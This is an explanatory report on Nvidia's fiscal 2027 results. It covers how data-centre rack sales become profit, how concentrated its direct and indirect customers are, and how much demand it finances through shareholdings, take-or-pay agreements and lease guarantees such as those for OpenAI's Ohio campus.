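# AI Chip Vendors' Profits and the Risk of a Fall in Data-Centre Demand

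## What do AI chip vendors sell, and how does a sale become profit?

AI chip vendors design and sell the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. Nvidia is the largest, and it competes with AMD, Broadcom and several cloud companies that have their own chips. In the three months to 25 October 2026, the third quarter of its fiscal year 2027, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion, both about double those of a year earlier. Products for data centres, the large buildings full of computers where AI models run, brought in $107.6 billion of that revenue. Chips for games, workstations, cars and other uses brought in about $8 billion.

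Nvidia needs its customers to keep buying to sustain profits on this scale. A cloud company buys data-centre hardware once and then uses it for years, so Nvidia's revenue in any quarter depends on how much new capacity its customers add, and hardly at all on how much they already run. If customers ordered less, the effect on Nvidia's profits would depend on what they are buying, which intermediaries they buy through, and which of Nvidia's costs would fall with its sales.

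### From chips to racks

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI. Training or running a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and most of these multiplications can be done at the same time. An ordinary processor, or CPU, has a modest number of powerful cores and suits step-by-step work. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, has tens of thousands of simpler cores that calculate in parallel. Nvidia first sold GPUs in 1999 to draw the images in video games. In 2006 it released CUDA, software that lets programmers use GPUs for other calculations, and researchers later found that neural networks ran well on them. Google's TPU is an accelerator with a different design.

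A large model does not fit into the memory of one accelerator, so operators spread it over dozens or thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results. An expensive chip waiting for data wastes money, so the connections matter about as much as the chips. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, writes that a big installation is worth the price only if the operator can keep the whole system busy, which depends on networking, memory, power and cooling as well as on the accelerator.

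This is why Nvidia moved from selling chips to selling complete systems. It bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020, released its own data-centre CPU in 2023, and in 2024 launched Blackwell, a liquid-cooled design that connects 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs so that they work as one machine. The successor, Vera Rubin, began shipping in the third quarter of fiscal 2027 and accounted for $20 billion of that quarter's revenue, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Customers can still buy modules and smaller subsystems, but the typical large order now consists of racks, which are cabinets that hold the processors, memory, switches and cabling.

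### The path of one rack

Nvidia designs the rack but owns almost none of the factories that make it. Its annual report for fiscal 2026 names the manufacturers. TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea are the foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply the memory. A packaging technique called CoWoS then puts processor and memory side by side on a common base, so data travels only a very short distance between them. Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test the finished products.

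Nvidia often sells its products to another manufacturer or a distributor, which builds them into servers and delivers the servers to whoever ordered them. This buyer is a direct customer. The cloud company that receives the servers is an indirect customer, even if it chose the equipment and negotiated for it. A large part of the revenue in Nvidia's accounts appears under companies headquartered in Taiwan, but in *Segment Information*, a note to the fiscal 2026 accounts, Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

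From there the rack goes to a data centre. By November 2026, Vera Rubin racks were running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. Google and Microsoft are hyperscalers, the few very large internet companies that build data centres at the greatest scale. They use some of the capacity for their own products and rent out the rest. CoreWeave and Nebius are neoclouds, newer companies whose main business is renting out accelerators. The tenants include the frontier labs, which train the most capable models. Anthropic, for instance, gets its Nvidia capacity through cloud providers.

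People and businesses pay an AI lab for its models, the lab (which may also be spending its investors' money) pays rent to a cloud company, and the cloud company pays for racks. The cloud company has to earn back the price of a rack over several years of rent, while Nvidia records the whole sale as revenue at about the time of delivery. If the rack later stands idle, the loss falls first on its owner, and it affects Nvidia when the owner decides on its next order.

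### From revenue to net income

An income statement starts with revenue, the value of what a company sold in the period, and subtracts costs one group at a time. The table shows this for two quarters of Nvidia's fiscal 2027. The third-quarter cost of revenue and gross profit are calculated from the margin and expenses that Nvidia published.

| $ billion | Second quarter | Third quarter | Third quarter, per $100 of revenue |
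|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 96.2 | 115.8 | 100 |
| Cost of revenue | 24.1 | 29.1 | 25 |
| Gross profit | 72.1 | 86.7 | 75 |
| Operating expenses | 8.4 | 9.2 | 8 |
| Operating income | 63.7 | 77.5 | 67 |
| Other income minus tax | −4.0 | −12.2 | −11 |
| Net income | 59.7 | 65.3 | 56 |

Cost of revenue covers the wafers, memory, packaging and assembly that go into the goods sold, plus any stock the company has written off. Revenue minus cost of revenue is gross profit, and gross profit as a share of revenue is the gross margin. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the third quarter, so goods it sold for $100 cost it about $25 to make.

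The shift to racks lowers Nvidia's gross margin. A rack brings in more money than the accelerators inside it would, but Nvidia spends part of that money on components from other companies. The gross margin fell from 75.0% in fiscal 2025 to 71.1% in fiscal 2026, and The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reports that Nvidia attributed the fall to the change to Blackwell systems and to charges for unsold stock.

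Operating expenses cover research and development, selling, and administration. In its filing for the second quarter, Nvidia (2026) reported $8.4 billion of these expenses, including $7.1 billion for research and development. About 31,000 of its 42,000 employees worked in research and development at the end of fiscal 2026, and their salaries don't depend on how many racks Nvidia ships in a given month. Subtracting operating expenses from gross profit gives operating income, the profit from selling chips and systems, which was $77.5 billion, or 67% of revenue.

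Net income is operating income plus "other income", which covers interest and gains or losses on investments, minus tax. Other income matters little for most manufacturers, but Nvidia owns large stakes in other companies. In the first half of fiscal 2027 its other income reached $24.1 billion, nearly all of it from $23.7 billion of gains on shares. From the second quarter to the third, operating income grew by 22% but net income grew by only 9%, because other income fell while the chip business stayed strong. Other income was $7.8 billion in the second quarter, and it must have dropped to about $2 billion or less in the third if Nvidia paid tax at the 16% to 18% it expects for the full year. Operating income is therefore a better guide to how durable chip profits are, since a rise in the value of a shareholding can lift net income even in a quarter when the company sells no more racks than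 before.

### Few factories, early promises

Nvidia is a "fabless" company, meaning that it designs chips and leaves the manufacturing to others (a "fab" is a chip factory). This keeps its fixed costs low. At the end of July 2026, its property and equipment had a book value of $14.3 billion, less than half the value of its inventories and about a seventh of a single quarter's revenue. Depreciation and amortisation, the charge for assets wearing out or ageing, came to $2.1 billion for the half-year, on revenue of $177.8 billion. On the face of it, Nvidia can order fewer wafers when demand falls, while a foundry must still bear the cost of its machines.

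In practice it can do so only for wafers it has not yet promised to buy. Chip production takes months, new production lines take years, and every large vendor wants the same memory and packaging. To secure its share, Nvidia places orders that it cannot cancel, sometimes earlier than it used to, and may pay premiums or deposits. It also releases a new generation of chips every year, which Kerravala (2026) says in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* is possible only with a supply chain planned years ahead. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in November that the supply agreements run to the end of the decade. According to Shilov, these commitments had reached $390 billion. So a cost that varies with sales in the income statement can be fixed until the commitment ends.

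Nvidia's H20 is a small example of how a loss of demand reduces profit. Nvidia designed this accelerator to satisfy American export rules for China. In April 2025 the US government told the company that it would need a licence to sell the chip there, and demand dropped. That quarter, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and parts in stock and for purchases it had committed to but no longer needed. Such a charge, called an inventory provision, counts as cost of revenue, so it lowered the quarter's gross margin to about 60%, some ten points below what it would otherwise have been. Licences granted in August 2025 led to only about $60 million of H20 sales. Nvidia absorbed the loss easily because demand for its other products was growing fast, but it could not rely on that growth if its main product line stopped selling.

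### What a fall in demand can mean

People who predict a fall in demand for AI chips may mean quite different things. The mildest is slower growth, which Nvidia already expects, at least in percentage terms. If it meets its fourth-quarter forecast, its revenue for fiscal 2027 will be about $424 billion, almost double the previous year's $216 billion. Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, reports that the company forecasts growth of 75% for fiscal 2028, a figure it raised from 70% in November. That would bring revenue to some $740 billion, a larger increase in dollars than in fiscal 2027.

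Slower growth hurts chip vendors through their commitments to buy parts from suppliers. If Nvidia ordered enough parts for sales to grow by 75% and they grew by only 30%, its revenue would set another record, but it would have many components that it could not use on time.

The fourth-quarter forecast shows the same slowing, but milder. Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion, 12% more than in the third quarter, but the fourth quarter has fourteen weeks instead of thirteen. Revenue per week would grow by about 4%, after total revenue rose 20% in the third quarter. Nvidia also expects a gross margin of 71% to 72% and operating expenses of about $11 billion. At the midpoint of its forecast, operating income per week would be slightly lower than in the third quarter. The forecast may well prove cautious, since third-quarter revenue was almost $7 billion more than analysts had expected.

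A lower level of orders is more serious, and it can happen even if nobody uses less AI. If a cloud company with 1,000 racks adds 500 one year and 400 the next, its fleet is still growing, but its supplier's sales to it have fallen by a fifth. In the table, $100 of revenue leaves $67 of operating income after $25 of costs and $8 of operating expenses. If Nvidia sells 10% fewer racks at the same price and can buy 10% fewer parts, revenue falls to $90, costs to $22.50, and operating income to $59.50, a drop of 11%. If it has to pay for the surplus parts anyway and cannot use them later, costs stay at $25 and operating income falls to $57, a drop of 15%.

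Lower prices have that second result immediately. If Nvidia ships as many racks as before for 10% less, it collects $90 for every $100 it collected before but still has to buy the same parts, so operating income again falls to $57. The foundry and the memory makers might be unaffected, because their volumes have not changed. The fall would appear only in Nvidia's revenue and margin, not in shipment figures.

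A falling margin on its own is weak evidence of falling prices, because more expensive components can also reduce it. Blackwood lists memory costs among the open questions about Nvidia's results. Nvidia forecasts a lower margin but higher revenue for the fourth quarter.

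## How much of the revenue comes from a few buyers?

A 10% fall in Nvidia's orders could come from hundreds of customers each buying a little less, or from one large customer that stops buying. Nvidia publishes quarterly figures that help show which is more likely, but they are easy to misread. Its revenue became less concentrated between the quarter to April 2026 and the next, but by much less than a comparison of the published figures would imply. Three customers brought in 54% of revenue in the quarter to April, while Nvidia listed only one large customer, with 16%, in the next.

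### The 10% rule

American accounting standards require a listed company to disclose every customer that accounts for 10% or more of its revenue. The company must give the size of the sales and the business segment that made them, but it doesn't have to name the customer. Companies under common control count as one customer, so a large group can't stay under the 10% threshold by ordering through several subsidiaries.

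The table gives the shares that Nvidia has disclosed, up to July 2026. They cover direct customers only.

| Fiscal quarter | Revenue, $ billion | Direct customers with 10% or more | Their combined share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2026 | 44.1 | 16%, 14% | 30% |
| Second, 2026 | 46.7 | 23%, 16% | 39% |
| Third, 2026 | 57.0 | 22%, 15%, 13%, 11% | 61% |
| First, 2027 | 81.6 | 21%, 17%, 16% | 54% |
| Second, 2027 | 96.2 | 16% | 16% |

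The fourth quarter of fiscal 2026 is missing because American companies file an annual report instead of a quarterly one at the end of the year. Nvidia reported that one direct customer accounted for 22% of its revenue for the full year, or about $47 billion.

The threshold for listing a customer is 10% of revenue, so the dollar amount rises as the vendor grows. A customer with 9.9% is not listed at all. At Nvidia, a customer had to spend $4.4 billion to reach the threshold in the first quarter of fiscal 2026. Based on revenue for the third quarter of fiscal 2027, it would have to spend $11.6 billion. A customer could double its purchases over that time and still drop off the list. Nvidia does not name the listed customers, so outsiders cannot tell directly whether a 16% customer in one quarter is the same company as the 16% customer in the next.

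### Three customers over two quarters

For the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia listed one direct customer, which accounted for 16% of revenue. For the half-year to the same date, it listed three, which accounted for 16%, 15% and 13%. So at least two customers were large enough to be listed for the half-year but not for its second quarter.

The 15% and 13% customers did most of their buying in the first quarter. Half-year revenue was $177.8 billion, so the 15% customer spent about $26.7 billion. It spent less than $9.6 billion of that in the second quarter, or it would have been on the quarterly list. It therefore spent at least $17.1 billion in the first quarter, about 21% of that quarter's revenue. The same calculation puts the 13% customer's first-quarter share at about 16% or more. Nvidia's first-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026) confirms this, listing three direct customers at 21%, 17% and 16%.

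The two sets of figures can be matched in only one way, except that it is unclear which customer had 17% and which had 16%. The letters in the table are only labels, and the ranges allow for rounding in the published shares.

| | Half-year share | First-quarter share | Second-quarter share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer A | 16% | 16% or 17% | 16% |
| Customer B | 15% | 21% | between 8% and 10% |
| Customer C | 13% | 17% or 16% | between 8% and 10% |

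Customers A, B and C together bought about 35% of what Nvidia sold in the second quarter, down from 54% in the first. Nvidia's quarterly list of large customers includes only A, at 16%, because B and C had each fallen just below the 10% disclosure threshold.

Customer B was Nvidia's largest direct customer in the first quarter. In the second, it cut its purchases by more than 40%, but Nvidia's total revenue still rose by 18%. Nvidia was short of supply at the time, so other buyers were waiting for whatever B did not take. They would not be waiting in a downturn, so a similar cut could do more harm. It's also unclear whether anyone's demand fell, because a direct customer is often not the company that will use the chips.

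### The companies that place the orders

Nvidia's direct customers include distributors, circuit-board makers, system integrators (firms that assemble and install equipment for others), cloud companies, AI labs and two kinds of server maker. Original equipment manufacturers, such as Dell, sell servers under their own brands. Original design manufacturers, the largest of which are mostly Taiwanese, build servers for big clients such as the hyperscalers.

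A direct customer's share of revenue can therefore overstate or understate how much Nvidia depends on that customer. A server maker with 16% of Nvidia's revenue may be filling orders for dozens of companies, and if one of them cancels, the server maker's purchases may hardly change. A hyperscaler might buy 9% of Nvidia's output directly and another 9% through server makers. It would then be one of Nvidia's largest final buyers but would not appear on the list.

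Nvidia also divides its revenue by the country where each direct customer has its headquarters, which narrows down who A, B and C are. In the first quarter, all customers based in Taiwan brought in $12.0 billion, or just under 15% of revenue. Each of the three large customers accounted for at least 16%, so none was Taiwanese. Sales to companies based in China and the rest of the world were smaller still, so all three must have been American. This suggests they were hyperscalers buying for themselves, American server makers, or a mixture.

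In the second quarter, revenue from customers based in Taiwan rose sharply to $27.0 billion, while revenue from American customers fell from $63.8 billion to $60.1 billion. No Taiwanese company reached 10% of the total, so the $27.0 billion came from at least three of them. Most likely, orders for some of the same final buyers moved from two large American accounts to several Taiwanese manufacturers. Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers, which it reports separately, grew by 13% in that quarter, so the final buyers as a group had not cut back. This explanation also fits Nvidia's estimate that most of its data-centre sales to Taiwanese customers are for American and European users. The published figures contain no sign of a large final buyer pulling out, though they don't prove that B's clients simply changed manufacturer.

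The change of route also affected the share of revenue from customers based outside the United States, which people use to judge how widely Nvidia sells. That share rose from 22% to 38% in one quarter. Some of the increase may be international expansion, but the 38% includes racks that American cloud companies order through Taiwanese manufacturers.

### The buyers behind them

Nvidia has to estimate how much revenue comes from each indirect customer, using purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data. It doesn't publish the individual estimates, but it says that a limited number of indirect customers generate a significant amount of revenue, and that some account for 10% or more each. It describes cloud companies and AI labs as both direct and indirect customers, since they can buy directly or through other companies.

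A change in Nvidia's accounts shows roughly how much one unnamed customer bought. In the second quarter of fiscal 2027, Nvidia moved the customer into its hyperscale category because the customer's business model had changed, and it restated earlier periods to match. The difference between the old and new figures is the amount that customer bought, about $5.2 billion in the first quarter of fiscal 2027 and $4.7 billion a year earlier. The $4.7 billion was nearly 11% of Nvidia's revenue at the time, but it matches neither of the only two direct customers listed for that quarter, which accounted for 16% ($7.0 billion) and 14% ($6.2 billion). The customer was probably a final buyer that got at least some of its equipment through other companies, and so did not show up under the 10% rule.

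Only rough bounds are possible for the rest. Hyperscale customers accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the third quarter of fiscal 2027. If five companies made up nearly all of that, they bought $12 billion each on average, or about 10% of Nvidia's total revenue. Their real shares are surely uneven, so one or two companies could be well above 10%.

Some companies rent Nvidia hardware and buy none, so they are neither direct nor indirect customers. Nvidia estimates that one of them, an unnamed "AI research and deployment company", contributed "a meaningful amount" of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers, but it gives no figure. The company is very probably OpenAI, which describes itself in the same words. If it rented less, several cloud companies would each order slightly less from Nvidia at the same time, and the disclosed revenue shares would not necessarily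 change.

### Unpaid bills

Nvidia must also disclose large concentrations in its receivables (unpaid customer bills). At the end of July 2026, receivables totalled $63.1 billion, and five direct customers owed 70% of that (22%, 14%, 13%, 11% and 10%). In April, three customers owed 64% of $40.7 billion.

Only one direct customer, customer A, reached 10% of revenue in the quarter to July, so at least four of the five debtors each accounted for less than that. This is further evidence that customer A's 16% share, taken alone, understates how concentrated the revenue is. The largest debtor owed about $13.9 billion. If that was customer A, the debt equalled about 90% of its purchases in the quarter, and if it was another customer, the debt exceeded its purchases in the quarter.

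Receivables are a poor guide to who buys the most, because they depend on when a customer took delivery and how long it has to pay. Nvidia normally expects payment shortly after delivery but gives some customers with strong credit ratings between 90 days and a year. These customers will have a larger share of the unpaid bills than of the revenue. The 70% measures how much Nvidia would have at stake if one of a few companies paid late, which is a separate risk from losing that company's future orders.

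### Hyperscalers and everyone else

Since the start of fiscal 2027, Nvidia has split its data-centre revenue into two groups. "Hyperscale" covers the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies. "AI Clouds, Industrial & Enterprise" covers neoclouds, ordinary businesses, and governments that pay for national AI systems (known as sovereign customers). Because Nvidia groups this revenue by type of company, the split avoids some of the problems with the figures for direct customers.

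| Fiscal 2027 | Hyperscale, $ billion | Other data-centre revenue, $ billion | Hyperscale share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 43.1 | 32.2 | 57% |
| Second quarter | 48.7 | 40.3 | 55% |
| Third quarter | 60.1 | 47.5 | 56% |

The third-quarter split comes from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of Nvidia's results filing. By its figures, revenue from the second group almost tripled in a year, while hyperscale revenue grew by about 70%.

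The boundary between the groups is less firm than it looks in the table. Nvidia originally reported an almost even split for the first quarter, $37.9 billion to $37.4 billion. Reclassifying one company whose business model had changed raised the hyperscale share from 50% to 57% without any change in sales.

A bigger difficulty is that hyperscalers also rent from neoclouds. A hyperscaler may have customers waiting but no finished building with enough electricity, and a neocloud with a working data centre can provide capacity sooner. Microsoft, for example, has rented capacity from both CoreWeave and Nebius. The neocloud buys the racks, so Nvidia counts the sale in the second group, even though a hyperscaler's rent pays for them. Nvidia listed hyperscalers' use of AI clouds among the reasons the second group grew by 25% in the quarter to July.

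It does not publish how much of the second group's revenue depends on such rentals. If a quarter of the $47.5 billion did, hyperscalers would account, directly or indirectly, for $72 billion of third-quarter revenue, or 67% of the data-centre total. If half did, their share would be 78%. These fractions are only illustrations, but any dependence on such rentals would put the hyperscalers' share above 56%.

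### Where the operating income comes from

Nvidia's profit depends on data centres even more than its revenue does. The company reports its results in two segments. Compute & Networking contains the data-centre systems and a much smaller car business, while Graphics contains chips for games and workstations.

| Second quarter, fiscal 2027 | Revenue, $ billion | Operating income, $ billion | Operating income as share of revenue |
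|---|---|---|---|
| Compute & Networking | 88.3 | 62.7 | 71% |
| Graphics | 7.9 | 3.9 | 49% |
| Total | 96.2 | 66.6 | 69% |

Compute & Networking earned 94% of the combined operating income of Nvidia's two segments. That combined figure is $2.9 billion higher than the $63.7 billion of operating income in Nvidia's income statement, because the company does not charge employees' share awards and some central costs to either segment.

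Nvidia's Graphics segment is profitable and would be a large chip company on its own, but it is too small to make up for a bad year in data centres. If Compute & Networking's operating income fell by just over 6%, Nvidia would lose as much as Graphics earns. Compute & Networking also receives nearly all of the revenue from the large direct customers. At that segment's average margin, customer A's purchases of $15.4 billion produced about $11 billion of operating income, nearly three times as much as all buyers of Nvidia's gaming and workstation chips combined.

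### Is the customer base broadening?

In its first-quarter report, Nvidia attributed the half of its data-centre revenue that came from outside the hyperscalers to "continued diversification of customers". There is some evidence for this. The three largest direct customers' share of revenue fell from 54% to about 35% in a single quarter, even after correcting for the 10% rule. Businesses and governments also have their own budgets, and a ministry that wants a national AI system will not drop the plan because an American cloud company had a poor year.

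However, the trend is less steady than the annual growth rates suggest. The second group made up 41% of data-centre revenue in the second quarter of fiscal 2026, about 31% in the third, and 44% a year after that. Its share therefore rose about 13 percentage points from the third-quarter low, but only three from the quarter before it. In the latest quarter, hyperscale revenue grew faster than the second group's, by 23% against 18%.

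A longer customer list also doesn't mean more independent sources of money. Suppose that five cloud companies each buy 12% of Nvidia's output, and each rents a quarter of its new racks to the same AI lab. That lab is then the indirect source of 15% of Nvidia's revenue. If a sixth and a seventh cloud company start buying and also rent to the lab, Nvidia depends on it just as much. The frontier labs rent from several clouds at once, including both hyperscalers and neoclouds, so one lab's budget can affect sales to both groups, which Nvidia reports separately.

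If an AI lab gives up a rack it rents from a cloud company, the cloud company can rent it to someone else, so Nvidia's revenue depends less on each lab than it would if the labs bought chips directly. While computing power is scarce, another lab would probably take the space within weeks, and Nvidia's sales might not change. This protection is weaker if several labs cut back at once, which could easily happen because they sell similar products and raise money from many of the same investors.

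The newer buyers also tend to be financially weaker. In its second-quarter report, Nvidia wrote that neoclouds and AI labs have strong demand but cannot yet obtain long-term infrastructure contracts and investment-grade financing. Nvidia has begun to use its own balance sheet to help some of them, while it expects the large cloud companies to keep securing their own land, power and buildings. As Nvidia's sales spread beyond those large companies, it depends less on a few buyers, but more of its revenue comes from customers that could run out of money.

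There is a sound case that orders come from a broader group of companies, but only a weak one that the spending that ultimately pays for them does too. Nvidia could clear up much of the doubt by disclosing what share of its revenue traces back to the unnamed AI company and what share of neocloud purchases hyperscalers rent. It must have at least a rough estimate of the first figure, since it calls the amount meaningful.

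## How much of the demand does Nvidia finance itself?

Nvidia buys shares in AI labs and neoclouds with weak credit, promises to rent capacity they fail to sell, and guarantees their leases. It also gives some of its stronger customers up to a year to pay. Such help from a supplier is usually called vendor financing.

Colette Kress, the finance chief, said on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August that the AI labs Nvidia expects to support with its balance sheet would contribute "roughly a quarter of our business next year". That would be about $185 billion if revenue reaches the $740 billion or so that Nvidia now forecasts for fiscal 2028.

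This figure seems to cover everything those labs will need, including chips they could have paid for without help. One of them has already secured substantial capacity on its own credit. The figure also leaves out neoclouds whose lenders rely on Nvidia's promises. It gives a fair idea of how much business depends on labs with weak credit, but is a poor measure of the money Nvidia has put in.

The table lists the main forms of support, with amounts from Nvidia's filing for the quarter to July 2026.

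| Form of support | Amount | Nvidia loses money if | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in other companies | $99 billion held, $25 billion promised | their value falls | now |
| Agreements to buy neoclouds' unsold capacity | $36 billion | neoclouds find no better-paying tenants | fiscal 2028 |
| Leases that Nvidia plans to pass on | $20 billion | nobody takes them over | fiscal 2028 |
| Guarantees of customers' leases | $108.5 billion | the tenant defaults | fiscal 2029 for most |
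| Unpaid customer bills | $63.1 billion | a customer doesn't pay | now |

Adding these amounts together would be misleading, because the shares are assets that Nvidia could sell, while the guarantee figure is the most it might have to pay over two decades.

By 25 October, the most Nvidia could have to pay under the guarantees had risen to $118 billion, and it had paid nothing so far, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Shilov puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers in November at $540 billion. Suppliers account for $390 billion of that, which leaves about $150 billion for customers. The guarantees would make up most of the customer share.

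### Shares in customers

Nvidia's shareholdings grew from $40 billion to $99 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027. Nvidia bought $42.4 billion of shares, sold $7.2 billion, and recorded $23.7 billion of gains. By August it had invested nearly $50 billion in frontier labs. It has promised another $25 billion, subject to conditions, to labs, infrastructure financiers and other private companies. It expected to pay $18 billion of that by January 2027.

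A shareholding can lose value without anyone defaulting. Nvidia revalues its shares in listed companies every quarter at the market price. It records most shares in private companies at the price it paid, and changes that value only when another investor buys similar shares at a different price or when the company is clearly worth less. A fall in a private lab's value may therefore appear in the accounts only months later, when the lab next raises money.

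Nvidia counts the listed shares it owns among its sources of cash, but in July it could not have sold most of them quickly. Short-term lock-ups, which are agreements not to sell for a set period, covered $36.9 billion of its holdings.

### Renting what neoclouds cannot sell

A bank that lends for a new data centre usually wants a long contract with a strong tenant. A neocloud that signs one has no space left for the many smaller customers it would like to serve. In the second quarter of fiscal 2027, Nvidia began to offer an alternative. The neocloud buys Nvidia's hardware, and Nvidia agrees to pay for part of the capacity, typically for six years, whether or not it uses that capacity (a "take-or-pay" agreement). The neocloud can take the capacity back at any time and rent it to someone else for more. If the neocloud does well enough, Nvidia receives a share of the rent.

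Suppose Nvidia promises to rent a block of a neocloud's capacity for $300 million a year if the neocloud doesn't rent it to anyone else. If the market rent is $400 million, the neocloud rents to other tenants and Nvidia pays nothing. If the market rent falls to $150 million, the neocloud rents to Nvidia, which pays $300 million for capacity it could resell for half as much. Nvidia ends up with the capacity only when nobody else wants it at that price. In financial terms, it has sold the neocloud a put option, a right to sell at a fixed price.

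Payments under the $36 billion of agreements could reach $6 billion in fiscal 2028 and $8 billion in fiscal 2029. Each agreement shrinks as other customers or Nvidia's own researchers use the capacity.

Nvidia has also signed leases of about fifteen years on data centres that it doesn't intend to occupy. The leases start in fiscal 2028 and 2029 and will cost $20 billion in total, most of it after fiscal 2031. Nvidia expects to reassign them to other companies and will pay the rent until it does. A further $29 billion of cloud contracts buys computing that Nvidia needs for its own research on open AI models and self-driving software, though some of the sellers are probably also its customers.

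### OpenAI's leases in Ohio

The largest single item is a set of guarantees for a data-centre campus in Pike County, Ohio, where SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will be OpenAI's landlord. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Nvidia was considering a $250 billion backstop for a 10-gigawatt campus, plus $350 billion of financing for chips. By late August, Nvidia had cut the backstop to less than $120 billion, according to *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026). The guarantees Nvidia signed are capped at $105 billion and cover about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, with an option to support another 3.8 gigawatts.

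Nvidia is, in substance, guaranteeing part of OpenAI's rent. According to Nvidia's own filing, the guarantees apply to defined portions of the lease and power bills, and certain defaults by the tenant trigger the payments. *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026), which is less detailed and was published nine days before the filing, describes the guarantees as protecting the value of the data centres and not OpenAI's rent.

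The exposure builds up slowly because each guarantee starts when its lease does, and SB Energy expects to finish the first of nine phases in fiscal 2029. The amount at risk then declines over each phase's twenty-year lease as OpenAI pays. The guarantees end early if OpenAI earns a high enough credit rating. Almost none of the $105 billion in guarantees would therefore be in force if a crash came in 2027, but most of it might be by the early 2030s.

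In return, the campus will use only Nvidia's systems, with limited exceptions. Kress told investors that a gigawatt of Vera Rubin capacity brings Nvidia about $40 billion, so filling the Ohio site once would bring in roughly $170 billion. The buildings could then house several later generations of hardware. The potential sales help to explain why Nvidia would accept such a large liability, but OpenAI or its backers still have to find the money for the chips.

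Nvidia is providing similar credit support for a second, unnamed frontier lab, covering nearly 2 gigawatts. That may partly explain why guarantees outside the Ohio project rose from $3.5 billion in July to about $13 billion in October.

### Time to pay, and other people's money

The long payment terms that Nvidia gives its most creditworthy customers are also loans, though without a loan agreement. Between January and July 2026, the amount customers owed Nvidia rose from $38.5 billion to $63.1 billion. If it had grown in line with quarterly revenue, it would have reached about $54 billion, so slower payment and the timing of deliveries account for the other $9 billion.

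These customers are very unlikely to default. The main drawback of the longer terms is that Nvidia receives the cash later than it records the profit. Customers also give Nvidia credit. They paid it $15.6 billion in advance during the half-year, though it had earned most of that by July.

The biggest plan involves little of Nvidia's own money so far. In August, Nvidia signed preliminary, non-binding agreements with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR, aimed at raising more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. The investment firms would decide which projects to fund, and Nvidia could choose to provide limited "residual-value support" for some of them.

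Residual value is what equipment is worth when a lease ends. If a lender expects to sell a $100 rack for $30 after several years, and the supplier has guaranteed $25, the supplier must pay $10 if the rack sells for only $15. Under such a guarantee, Nvidia would lose money if second-hand prices fell below the guaranteed value, even if every tenant paid rent on time.

### The route of one dollar

Suppose Nvidia pays $1 for new shares in an AI lab. Its cash falls by $1 and its shareholdings rise by $1, so its income statement doesn't change. According to Nvidia, AI companies spend about 70% of their venture funding on computing, so the lab might pay 70 cents in rent to a cloud company. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive as of August, put the cost of a gigawatt of data-centre capacity at about $60 billion, of which about $40 billion goes to Nvidia. If all the rent went towards repaying that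 cost, about 47 of the 70 cents would reach Nvidia as revenue. At its third-quarter margin, Nvidia would make about 31 cents of operating income.

The true share is smaller, because rent also covers electricity, interest and the cloud company's profit, and because labs also use other companies' accelerators. So Nvidia's investments do not lead directly to an equal amount of sales.

Nvidia's investment in an AI lab can lead to sales worth more than the investment, because a lab with more capital can sign longer leases. If a cloud company accepts a $4 lease because the lab has an extra $1 of capital, the cloud company borrows against the lease and buys all the racks at the start. Nvidia books the revenue from those racks immediately, but the lab will owe the rent over several years and has yet to earn the money from its own customers.

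The profit on those racks is part of Nvidia's operating income. If a later investor pays twice as much per share in the lab, Nvidia's $1 stake is worth $2, but the extra $1 counts only towards net income.

Nvidia's gains on its investments came to $23.7 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027, or 17% of its profit before tax. About $20 billion of that was on shares it still held.

Operating income removes the distortion from gains on customers' shares, but it still includes sales that Nvidia helped to fund by buying those shares. Cash is a useful check because money Nvidia invests in a customer reduces its cash balance, even though it never appears as an expense.

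In the first half of fiscal 2027, Nvidia had operating income of $117.3 billion. Its operations generated $74.4 billion of cash, after tax and increases in inventory and customers' unpaid bills. It spent $4.4 billion of this on property, equipment and intangible assets, and $35.2 billion on shares in other companies, net of sales, which left $34.8 billion. In the same period, Nvidia paid $45.3 billion to its own shareholders and raised nearly $25 billion by issuing bonds. It was not in difficulty, because it could have cut its share buybacks at any time, but it had much less cash left over than one would expect from its profits.

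### Why the losses would come together

Nvidia's sales and the success of the companies it supports both depend on demand for AI computing. A bank, by contrast, tries to lend to businesses that are unlikely to fail at the same time. Bankers call Nvidia's position wrong-way risk, meaning that the amount at stake grows just as the other party becomes less able to pay.

If people and businesses spent less on AI than the labs expect, investors would value the labs lower, so Nvidia's shares in them would be worth less. Labs would rent less, so Nvidia would have to pay for more of the neoclouds' unused capacity under the take-or-pay agreements. Rents and second-hand prices would fall, and a lab might miss a lease payment. All of these companies would also order fewer racks.

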